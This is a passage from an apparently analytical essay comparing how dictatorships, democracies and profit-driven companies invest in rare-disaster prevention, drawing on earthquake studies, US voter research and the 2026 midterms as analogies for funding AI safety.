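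Democracies scored higher in every decade. After allowing for religion, legal tradition, geography and population density, their lead was more than 0.85 standard deviations throughout, and more than one standard deviation in four of the six decades. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) A method that selects the control variables automatically gave smaller but still large leads of 0.74 in the 1990s and 0.81 in the 2000s.

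Whatever far-sightedness score one picks, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeds it. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers in the 2010s, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the twenty lowest. Economic growth, however, varied almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, so some autocracies did grow very fast. Millemaci and colleagues conclude that those governments probably pursued growth because it served the regime, not out of unusual concern for their citizens' future.

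The score's weakness is that three of its six ratings concern public debate, measuring whether leaders give reasons for their policies, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. Democratic politicians have to do these things to win votes and get laws passed, but a dictator could plan carefully for the next fifty years without explaining himself to anyone. Democracies may therefore score higher partly because of how Millemaci and colleagues built the measure. Their published averages show how much each rating contributes.

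| Rating | All countries | Without high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give reasons for policies | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Leaders appeal to the common good | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Leaders respect counterarguments | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Spending goes to public goods, not favoured groups | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Everyone gets a good basic education | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Everyone gets good basic health care | 1.3 | 1.1 |

*Democracies' average lead over autocracies, in standard deviations of each rating, before other adjustments.*

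Democracies lead by more on the ratings of public debate, especially when the richest countries are left out. But they also lead by about one standard deviation on spending, education and health, so the choice of ratings explains only part of the gap. Even these three ratings may not be entirely neutral, because the experts had to judge whether schooling and health care were good enough for people to exercise their basic rights as citizens.

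Millemaci and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the last three ratings, and democracies still scored higher. This comparison is fairer, but there is less evidence that the three-part score captures concern for the future. When a government's score on all six ratings rises, its public investment tends to rise afterwards, which is some evidence that the full score does capture it. The three-part score does not predict investment in this way.

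It is also possible that countries with the right conditions for far-sighted government are more likely to become democracies. To address this, Millemaci and colleagues predicted democracy from how suitable the land was for irrigation and how long people's ancestors had lived under the medieval Church. Democracies usually had a larger lead by this method. But both factors could have affected schools and hospitals in ways other than through democracy, and Millemaci and colleagues advise treating these estimates with caution.

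The more serious limitation in applying the score to secure dictators is that it measures benevolence and patience together. Millemaci and colleagues first described their subject as long-term orientation, but changed the description because they could not separate long-term orientation from concern for citizens. Olson's bandit was not benevolent, and a similarly selfish ruler who neglected village schools because educated subjects might rebel would get a low score, even though he could still spend heavily to prevent a disaster that threatened his own rule. Millemaci and colleagues also compare all autocracies with all democracies, so their results can't show whether secure dictators do better than insecure ones.

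## Do secure governments prepare better for rare disasters?

Preparing for an earthquake is more like AI safety work than building a road is, because the government pays now, the disaster may not come for decades, and nobody gets much credit when a building stays standing. In *From the Political Economy Newsletter*, Plümper and Neumayer (2011) describe how a government can know that quake-proofing is in the public interest and still prefer projects that win support this year. Private owners have similar incentives, because safe construction costs more and a buyer can't tell from a finished house whether it was built safely. Building codes can solve this problem if officials enforce them. Plümper and Neumayer think governments could in principle bring earthquake deaths close to zero.

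Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a major earthquake each year. Using the yearly exit risks calculated earlier, an entrenched ruler with a 7% risk has about a one-in-eight chance of being in office when the earthquake comes, and an elected leader with a 37% risk has about a one-in-forty chance. A ruling party with a 2% yearly risk of losing power has a one-in-three chance. If time horizons determine how well governments prepare, entrenched rulers should prepare better than elected leaders, and long-lasting parties should prepare better still.

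Earthquakes differ from AI in two important ways. Geologists know from a long record which regions are in danger, even though they can't predict the date, and engineers have learned from past collapses, whereas there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Earthquake safety also involves no race between countries. A country that delays a housing project to check the concrete doesn't strengthen a foreign rival, and the rival's bad concrete doesn't endanger that country's buildings. Earthquake preparation is therefore a fair test of whether a government will pay for protection against a known danger, but not of whether it would give up a lead over a rival.

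### Earthquake deaths and ruling parties

The most relevant international comparison is *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention* (2011), in which Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper studied earthquake deaths between 1960 and 2005. They looked at years in which a country had an earthquake of at least magnitude 5, and allowed for the strength and depth of its earthquakes, its income and its population. The remaining differences in deaths are a rough measure of preparation, since similar earthquakes should kill similar numbers of people in equally well-prepared countries. They measured how earthquake-prone each country was by adding up the strength of its earthquakes above magnitude 6. As a check, they also used only earthquakes from 1900 to 1960, before the deaths they studied.

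Earthquakes of the same strength killed fewer people in countries where strong earthquakes were more likely. We would expect this if governments respond to danger, because a building code saves more lives where earthquakes are more frequent. Plümper and Neumayer contrast Japan, where most buildings can withstand an earthquake, with Spain, where few policymakers had considered the issue. In May 2011, an earthquake of only magnitude 5.1 killed nine people in the Spanish city of Lorca, though it was unusually shallow.

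Greater danger reduced death rates by less in poor countries, because they have more urgent uses for their money. At any given level of danger, Keefer and colleagues found more deaths in corrupt countries and in autocracies with less institutionalised ruling parties, and their 2010 working paper adds younger democracies. By that measure, established democracies and autocracies with strong parties have an advantage over governments of the same kind that lack such continuity.

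Gehlbach and Keefer (2007), in *Investment Without Democracy*, suggest that a strong party might matter because its leading members can act together if the autocrat tries to seize their property, so they can invest without much fear that he will. Their argument is about private investment, but something similar could apply to building codes. An official whose party expects to govern in thirty years has more reason to enforce a rule that will save lives after the present leader has died than an official who owes everything to that leader.

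The result therefore supports the idea that a party's continuity helps, but it doesn't show that a dictator who expects a long reign prepares better than one who expects to fall soon. A strong party may also keep its leader in office longer, which makes it hard to separate the party's security from the leader's.

The result is also hard to apply to AI. According to the working paper, well-placed governments did better partly because they reacted more strongly to a known danger. Without a record of past AI catastrophes, even they might behave more like Spain than Japan.

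### The 2023 earthquake in Turkey

Countries differ in many ways besides their politics, which makes them hard to compare. *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences* (Karagul, 2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing neighbourhoods on either side of municipal borders in the part of Turkey that the February 2023 earthquake struck. Adjacent neighbourhoods should have had similar shaking, but they had different local governments. Neighbourhoods in municipalities that the same party had run for more than 25 years suffered about 20% less destruction than adjacent neighbourhoods where power was contested.

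Karagul concludes that electoral competition can harm long-term policy when no institution restrains it, and recommends giving technical experts a share of the responsibility. A mayor who might lose the next election has more reason to allow cheap construction now, and can expect less blame if the buildings collapse twenty years later.

This is good evidence that security can improve preparation, but not that autocracy does, because all the mayors had to win elections. The study also measures how long a party, rather than any one mayor, had governed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, the AKP, did not yet exist in 1998, twenty-five years before the earthquake, so the long-ruling parties must have been its rivals or older parties that Karagul treats as its predecessors. Residents on the two sides of a border could also have differed in wealth or in the age of their homes, in which case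 local politics would explain less of the gap.

Turkey's national government is a much less encouraging example. *Political and Economic Implications of the Turkish Earthquakes* (2023), from the Berlin research institute SWP, argues that two decades under Erdoğan had concentrated power and weakened the institutions that should have protected people. The government had plenty of warning. An earthquake near Istanbul killed more than 17,000 people in 1999, and the state then tightened its building rules and introduced an earthquake tax. Experts had also warned specifically about the region hit in 2023.

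More than 20,000 buildings collapsed in Turkey's 2023 earthquakes, and the official death toll passed 50,000. Many of the buildings had been built after the 1999 reforms, and even the disaster agency's headquarters in Hatay province collapsed. SWP estimates that the earthquake tax had raised more than $38 billion, enough to build 800,000 apartments that met the new rules, and says it is unclear where the money went. Contractors with political connections made large profits by ignoring the rules, and some of those profits helped keep the government in power.

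In 2018, Erdoğan's government also let owners of illegal buildings register them for a fee. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counts more than twenty such amnesties since 1946, seven of them in the AKP's two decades in power. That is about one every three years under the AKP and one every four years before it. Long rule evidently did not make the party stricter about unsafe buildings. But Erdoğan still faced elections, and contractors could rely on an amnesty when an election approached, so his time horizon may have been shorter than his long tenure suggests.

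SWP also says that towns run by the opposition fared no better than those run by the AKP. This need not contradict Karagul, who compared municipalities by how long a party had held them, not by which party held them. Towns that often switch parties could build badly under every party. Karagul's comparison is better evidence about local government, because it measures the damage, while SWP gives no figures for its claim. But it can't test SWP's main argument. The neighbourhoods on both sides of each border had the same president, so any harm from centralised power would have affected both.

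### What does a dictator have to fear from a disaster?

A ruler's wish to stay in power encourages prevention only if disasters put his rule at risk. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2012) examined whether they do, using records of deaths, protests and leaders' time in office. In democracies, a disaster had little effect on a leader's chances of staying in office unless many people died. In autocracies, disasters led to more protests and shorter reigns, but the number of deaths made little difference.

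Plümper and Neumayer's explanation is that an autocrat depends on a small group of supporters, whom he can reward directly instead of protecting everyone. His supporters may also need less public protection. They note that a small ruling elite usually lives in well-built homes, and that the government can compensate its members for any losses.

A disaster can still threaten an autocrat because it brings together angry people with little to lose. But saving lives may not be his easiest way to deal with that threat because, as Quiroz Flores and Smith write, "dead people cannot revolt." When Cyclone Nargis hit Burma in 2008, the military government did not try to evacuate people. Within a week, soldiers were forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. Quiroz Flores and Smith also contrast the Chinese government's large relief operation after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan,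 a politically and economically important province, with its half-hearted response in remote Qinghai two years later.

Self-preservation therefore gives a dictator a reason to protect some places and people more than others. If an AI system could disable hospitals in a distant province, he might find it easier to control the resulting protests than to prevent the failure. He would have far more reason to prevent a loss of control over AI that threatened his army, his supporters and himself.

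In one of Quiroz Flores and Smith's comparisons, higher income went with fewer disaster deaths in democracies, but there was no clear link in the most autocratic systems. So an autocrat's long reign might make a country richer without making its people safer from disasters.

### Security without a capable state

Another test of the value of security uses experts' ratings of how likely a government is to stay in office and carry out its programme. Raschky (2008), in *Institutions and the losses from natural disasters*, compared these ratings with deaths in 2,792 disasters between 1984 and 2004. Each extra point on the 12-point scale was associated with about 4.9% fewer deaths, so six extra points would correspond to about a quarter fewer deaths.

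However, Cevik and Jalles (2023), in *Corruption Kills*, used ratings from the same source and found no statistically significant effect in data from 1980 to 2020. The results may differ because they looked at changes within countries, whereas Raschky mostly compared one country with another, and stable countries may have other advantages that save lives. Cevik and Jalles may also have missed a real effect, because they related deaths to the previous year's rating and a country takes decades to replace its unsafe buildings.

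They found more deaths where corruption was worse. They describe the gap between the most and least corrupt countries as sixfold, but their published coefficients seem to imply a difference of only about 13%. It is still plausible that corruption increases deaths because, as Plümper and Neumayer point out, strict rules in a corrupt country can give inspectors more opportunities to collect bribes. A patient ruler could therefore pass an excellent building code and save hardly anyone. *How Do Institutions Affect the Impact of Natural Disasters?* similarly finds that effective government goes with better disaster management, while measures of a country's formal rules reveal little.

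Research on air pollution also suggests that a long horizon is not enough. In *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, Cao and Ward (2015) argue that governments provide slow-acting public goods when they need broad support to stay in power and also have capable officials and a regime durable enough to make planning worthwhile. The usual theory, which considers only how much support a leader needs, did poorly in their tests. Stable democracies with capable states controlled pollution better than autocracies did.

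This fits the earlier formula, which multiplies patience, stake and ability. But Cao and Ward measure patience by the durability of the regime, so a democracy can score well even if it replaces its president every four years. Air pollution is also easier to notice than a weak foundation or a flaw in an AI system, so governments may find it easier to act on.

Democracy seems to need capable institutions too if it is to protect people from disasters. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) compared how many people needed emergency help in an average disaster in each of 125 countries with the country's level of democracy and a rating of its government. The rating covered corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. More democratic countries had fewer people who needed help only where government was rated at about Poland's level or above. Among countries rated below Bangladesh,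 the more democratic ones had more people who needed help.

The study estimates that one extra point of democracy on a ten-point scale goes with about 31% fewer people affected by disasters in a country whose government scores 8 out of 10, and about 30% more in a country whose government scores 2. These estimates compare different countries. Changes within countries over time showed no significant effect, so the study can't establish that a country would become safer by becoming more democratic.

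Among the least democratic countries, better government was unexpectedly associated with more people affected by disasters, perhaps because competent officials keep fuller records of who needs help. The main data also left out Singapore, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait, which are among the best-run autocracies, so the result is weak evidence against the claim that a capable and secure autocracy could prepare well. In other studies, democracies and accountable governments do better on average. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn 2005) found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions, using data from 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* reports a similar pattern for institutions in more than 2,000 floods, using a model that the researchers tested on data not used to build it.

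Measures that make a ruler more secure can also weaken his state's ability to respond to disasters. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey purged almost 25,000 officers and nearly half of its generals, according to SWP. The army was almost absent on the first day after the 2023 earthquake and could mobilise only 3,500 soldiers. SWP attributes this partly to the purges and partly to operations abroad. If the purges made another coup less likely, they lengthened Erdoğan's time horizon even as they weakened the army's disaster response.

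### Why officials hide bad news

Officials who fear a ruler have a reason to conceal problems from him, and the reason is especially strong when the disaster is rare.

Suppose an inspector discovers that a new hospital would collapse in an earthquake. Reporting this would embarrass a powerful minister and cost the inspector his job. If he says nothing, he will be in trouble only if an earthquake exposes the fault while he is still in his post. If the yearly chance of an earthquake is 1% and he has five years left in the job, the chance of that is about 5%. Silence is safer for him unless the punishment for hiding the fault is at least twenty times as bad as the punishment for reporting it. An official who lies about the progress of a road is more likely to be caught, because anyone can see next year that the road is unfinished.

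The warning then has to reach the ruler. If it must pass through four officials and each passes on bad news 95% of the time, 81% of warnings arrive. If fear reduces each official's rate to 70%, only 24% arrive. Suppose three in ten hospitals are unsafe, and the ruler has heard nothing about a particular one. The chance that it is unsafe is about 7% if his officials are fairly honest and 25% if they are frightened. Even if he is willing to pay for every repair, he won't know which hospitals need them.

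Choosing officials for their loyalty makes this worse, because they may not recognise a problem. SWP reports that the head of Turkey's disaster agency came from the Directorate of Religious Affairs and had no experience of disaster relief. The government also slowed Twitter after the earthquake, although people were using it to organise rescues. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, says that Erdoğan complained about "disinformation" in a televised speech and that prosecutors began opening investigations within hours. An official who saw this would have learned that criticism was dangerous even when thousands of lives were at stake.

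A free press helps because its reports can reach a leader without going through his subordinates. The economist Amartya Sen argued that elections and uncensored criticism give governments good reasons to prevent famine. Ahlbom and Povitkina give the example of Turkey, where media criticism of emergency planning after disasters in the 1990s helped improve the response to a 2003 earthquake. When the Sichuan earthquake killed thousands of children in badly built schools, Chinese news reports concentrated on heroic rescuers and kept attention away from the failure to enforce building codes. The Turkish criticism came only after people had died, and with AI a government might not get the chance to learn from a first catastrophe.

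Elected governments and companies also miss warnings. Raschky points out that a central agency often knows too little about local needs, and cites research attributing New Orleans's inadequate flood protection before Hurricane Katrina to centralised decisions. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board that one of their teams had seen. Both failures happened without a dictator, though fear of a dictator gives people another reason to keep quiet.

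Security could make a dictator better or worse informed. A ruler with no serious rivals has less to fear from hearing that his hospitals are unsafe, while an insecure one might suspect a plot behind every complaint. But an entrenched ruler can also punish people more easily, and has had longer to surround himself with yes-men. An institutionalised party might make people more candid, because an official who angers the leader could still hope for a career under the next one. That would be another reason to expect such parties to prepare better, but the earthquake studies don't measure what officials report to their leaders.

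Governments that hide bad news also make the evidence on disasters less reliable. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, found that between 1987 and 2008, recorded deaths were lower in both the least and the most repressive countries than in those between. The harshest governments might prepare more because they expect little foreign aid or fear losing power. They might also underreport deaths. Costa cites South Africa, where recorded disaster mortality rose by 10% after apartheid while it fell by more than 90% across Africa. The apartheid government may have prepared better or counted fewer of the dead. If repressive governments generally undercount deaths, the true advantage of democracies is larger than these studies suggest.

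## How far do elections shorten governments' horizons?

An elected leader is more likely than a dictator to hear that a hospital is unsafe, but may gain few votes by repairing it, because voters notice a tax as soon as they pay it and can't see a disaster that didn't happen. If an earthquake comes fifteen years later and the hospital stands, the leader who funded the repairs has long since retired, and any credit goes to a successor.

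The economist William Nordhaus published the best-known model of this kind of incentive in 1975. In the model, a government can cut unemployment now, but this raises inflation later, and voters judge the government on recent results. According to Nordhaus (1989), the model predicts that governments will fight inflation early in a term and stimulate the economy as the next election approaches. It also predicts high inflation, because the political system as a whole has a short time horizon.

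Most studies have not found such a cycle in growth and unemployment. One possible reason is that workers and firms see the stimulus coming and raise wages and prices in advance, so it creates few jobs. Disaster spending is a better test of whether elections discourage long-term planning, because a government controls its spending on levees much more directly than it controls unemployment.

### What American voters reward

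*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in American counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004, looking at changes within each county and allowing for the national swing at each election. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief in this period and $195 million on preparedness.

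Preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 in damage within four years. After allowing for interest and the wear on levees and dams, they value all the future savings from a dollar at about $15. The margin of error on that figure is wide, from roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. These are averages, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first.

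Their tests gave little support to the idea that a successor takes the credit. About 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and voters didn't reward those either. Relief also didn't win many more votes if it came in the year before the election. Voters did reward money that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Relief that served a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did.

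If voters overlook public goods in general, giving presidents longer terms would not make preparedness more popular. But the test doesn't fully rule out short terms as a cause. Voters won't see a levee finished in March work before a November election unless there is a flood, and a flood would be more likely during a president's time in office if it lasted twenty years. AI safety research has both disadvantages, since nobody receives a direct payment from it and voters see nothing happen when it works.

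A catastrophe can make people care about prevention, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

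### Do politicians misread their voters?

Votes are indirect evidence of what people want, and surveys give different results. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69% said preventing disasters should come before relief and 20% said relief should come first. Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrust the government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, had similar results.

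Gilens and colleagues also asked people to imagine a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster prevention. This gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as making the same sacrifices for relief. In real referendums between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the disaster prevention measures that state legislatures proposed, compared with about 75% of legislatures' proposals in general. There were only eleven prevention measures, and some followed a recent disaster, so this is evidence that voters will pay for prevention but not that they prefer it to other spending.

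In *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, a March 2026 Georgia Tech article about this research, Nicholas Short says officials are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on disaster prevention. He adds that officials need to avoid waste, win support from both parties and explain what the money is for. The article also says that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first, but this goes further than the evidence, because the governors were imaginary and the survey was about disasters, with no war or recession competing for respondents' attention.

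An earlier survey found more modest support. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness 48%. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as reluctance to invest, while Gilens and colleagues interpret it as strong support. The second reading seems better because, by Bechtel and Mannino's own count, preparedness received only about 3% of federal spending on the two between 1985 and 2010.

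Bechtel and Mannino found no greater support for preparedness among people who had lived through a disaster, whether they measured exposure by respondents' own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. The most patient respondents allocated only about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. Information had a larger effect, as respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more, with similar effects across parties. This suggests that voters undervalue prevention partly because they don't know how well it works, and nobody can yet give them a comparable figure for AI.

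Politicians may be part of the problem. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2023), by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports a survey experiment with the public and state legislators. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. But the legislators said they paid less attention to voters' views on preparedness than on relief, even when voters were following the issue. Gilens and colleagues add that legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

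Healy and Malhotra's results can still be right, because voters can't reward what they haven't heard about. Suppose 60% of voters hear about a relief programme and 5% hear about a flood-control project. Even if those who hear about the project reward it 3.3 times as strongly, relief wins about 3.6 times as many votes as the project does. A legislator who favours relief has then misjudged what voters want but correctly predicted how they will vote. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test this explanation.

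If voters fail to reward prevention because they don't see it, publicity should help. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties between 1996 and 2000 than in the rest of the country. The counties may have differed in other ways, but the result is at least a hint that people will reward prevention they can see. Politicians may also overspend on visible precautions, and Healy and Malhotra suggest airport security after the attacks of September 2001 as a possible case.

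### What helps a democracy plan ahead?

Democracies with equally frequent elections differ greatly in how much they plan for the future. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, Belgium's public debt rose from 50% to 120% of national income, while Britain's fell from about 75% to below 30% (Jacobs 2004, *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*). Economic luck accounts for some of the difference, but much of it came from governments' choices about tax and spending. Jacobs uses the term "policy investment" for a policy that imposes burdens now for a benefit much later, and the question is what allows some elected governments to make one.

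In *Governing for the long term*, Jacobs (2011) argues that a government must meet three conditions to invest for the long term: it has to survive the electoral risk, predict that the investment will pay off, and have institutions capable of carrying it out. He developed the argument from the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. The policy scholar Jonathan Boston calls the first condition electoral safety. A government that expects to win comfortably can risk annoying voters for a few years. Its position is similar to that of the long-ruling parties in Turkish towns that suffered less earthquake damage.

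This supports part of Olson's argument, though the security came from a comfortable majority, which voters could still take away. A party can also be secure when its leader is not, as in Mexico, so a president in a final term may still face pressure from colleagues who hope to govern for another twenty years.

Another option is to give some decisions to people who don't face elections. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, so they can raise interest rates before an election without fearing for their jobs. An independent AI regulator could similarly delay a dangerous system even if the delay were unpopular. It would still depend on the legislature for its powers and probably for its budget, so politicians could take away its independence.

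Long projects also need lasting funding. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of levees and other flood protection, which it expected to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. California chose a different method in 2006, when 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. That single vote allowed the state to borrow the money, so supporters of the levees did not have to win funding again in each year's budget.

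A law can long outlast the leader who signs it. At the 37% yearly exit risk calculated earlier, an elected leader has less than a 3% chance of still being in office after ten years, while a law with a 5% yearly chance of repeal has about a 60% chance of still being in force. A leader who cares what happens in ten years therefore has good reason to pass a law instead of starting a programme that the next government can cancel. President George W. Bush's administration cancelled Project Impact, which had no such protection, in February 2001. An earthquake struck the Seattle area the same day, and the programme got some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

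The prospect of losing power can even encourage long-term commitments. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, explains that a leader who may lose the next election has a reason to limit what a successor can do, for example by signing an international treaty. A secure dictator has less need for such a treaty because he expects to make the later decisions himself. Harstad also says democracies seem more likely than other countries to join international agreements.

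But the same motive can produce weak commitments. In Harstad's account, leaders may want to bind future governments but not their own, so they might favour an AI safety law that takes effect just after the next election. A leader may also prefer a treaty that only she would honour, presumably so that voters who want the policy have to re-elect her.

Binding successors carries a particular risk with AI, because a rule that names specific tests could be out of date within a year. A better law would probably require developers to prove that their systems are safe and let a regulator update the tests. Courts could then enforce the law against companies and against a later government that ignored it. Jacobs's second obstacle would remain, because nobody knows how much a given amount of AI research will improve safety, whereas pension planners can estimate how many people will be over 65 in thirty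 years.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a major campaign subject. Voters were strongly hostile to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities in its exit polls opposed building them in their communities. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres.

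When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%. When asked in the same poll which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This resembles the evidence on disasters. In a referendum, people vote on a single subject, so they can act on an opinion that would hardly affect their choice of senator.

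The AI industry also spent heavily on the elections, with much of the money going through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the total for the AI and cryptocurrency industries at $250 million. Most of the races they entered were for safe seats. Twelve of the competitive races had results by the morning after the elections, and the industries' side had lost nine of them. They had spent $74.7 million on those nine races and $28.3 million on the three they won.

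These defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, but many Republicans would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats. If only 1% of voters chose mainly on AI, the issue can have decided only very close races.

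An earlier race, by contrast, might have led politicians to conclude that proposing AI rules was dangerous. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June. The two main networks of AI super PACs spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. But Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

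*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. The disaster research suggests that legislators act on what they believe about voters, so the industry's losses in November could make legislators more willing to regulate AI, even if AI had little to do with those losses.

### Catastrophe or data centres?

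Little of this public demand seems to be about an AI catastrophe. A poll in September 2026 found that Americans had become more worried about AI's effect on the environment over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). At the panel Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same panel that the industry's own warnings about job losses and other risks had added to an old distrust of technology companies.

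Some politicians do consider AI catastrophe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems but has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A representative with a two-year term has little career reason to promote such a bill unless the danger is close.

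The lawsuits of 2026 are similarly mixed evidence. Tech Policy Press reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. On 16 November, less than two weeks after the election, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Voters elect most state attorneys general, including California's, so elections did not stop the state from acting on a loss of control within four months. But the state acted after the damage, as governments do with disaster relief. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful only about disasters after which someone could still sue.

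Opposition to data centres could slow AI down, though it might not slow it much if developers build in the next county or another country. Any delay wouldn't count as investment in AI safety, because safety isn't the reason for it. Voters also need little patience to support this opposition. People who live near a proposed data centre avoid the noise and the demand for electricity straight away, while the companies and their customers bear most of the cost. Safety research and testing are more like flood control, which has to be funded long before its benefits appear. A politician could therefore satisfy angry voters by blocking a data centre without funding any safety testing.

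Elections in 2026 therefore seem to be advancing restrictions on AI while giving politicians little reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe. But politicians may not have much electoral reason to refuse, either. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending caused presidents no net loss of votes, and the same might be true of a safety programme costing a few dollars per voter. A leader who fears dying in a catastrophe could then fund the programme whether or not voters notice.

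## How far does pressure for quarterly profits cut spending on safety?

Chief executives have much the same problem as politicians, because investors see the cost of a safety programme in this quarter's profits but not the accidents it prevents. Listed American companies report profits every three months, and analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of them beforehand. Missing a forecast even slightly can hurt a company's share price. eBay's fell by 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

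An executive about to miss a profit forecast could cut safety spending to meet it. If many do, AI companies may guard poorly against a catastrophe, however well they understand the danger.

### Why clever investors don't prevent the cuts

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein showed why managers may sacrifice long-term value even when investors expect them to.

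Suppose a company can skip $1 million of safety checks this year, and the resulting accidents will cost it $3 million later. Skipping the checks leaves the company $2 million worse off. But investors see only the reported profit, and because high profits tend to last, they value the company at $5 more for every extra dollar of profit. Skipping the checks therefore adds $5 million to its market value today.

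Investors eventually learn that companies do this, and subtract $1 million from every company's reported profit before they value it. They can't tell whether a manager paid for the checks, so they subtract it even if she did. Her company's market value is then $5 million lower than if she had skipped them, so she skips them too. Investors now value companies correctly on average, but every company is still $2 million worse off.

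In this example, the manager skips the checks if she gives today's share price more than 29% of the weight in her decision and the company's true value the rest. An executive who fears dismissal or plans to sell shares this year could easily give the share price more weight than that. A founder whom nobody can dismiss might give it less, so the argument that secure dictators invest more in safety may also apply to founders like this.

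Security helps less if the victims are outsiders. If the company would have to pay only $1.2 million of the $3 million, the manager skips the checks once today's share price makes up 4% of what she cares about. If it would pay less than $1 million, even an owner who ignored the share price would skip them. An AI catastrophe could easily cost far more than the company responsible could pay.

Stein's argument also depends on investors being unable to see the spending or judge its value. Chicago Booth's *The Equation* points out that most shareholders and analysts don't fully understand the risks a company takes, so they go by its earnings. Publishing a safety budget would help only if outsiders could tell whether the money made the company's AI systems safer, and even the researchers who spend it often can't be sure of that.

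### What finance executives admit

Many finance executives say they would give up some of their company's value to make its profits smoother. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 more. The main results come from about 300 answers from listed companies. Of these executives, 78% would sacrifice some value: 52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount.

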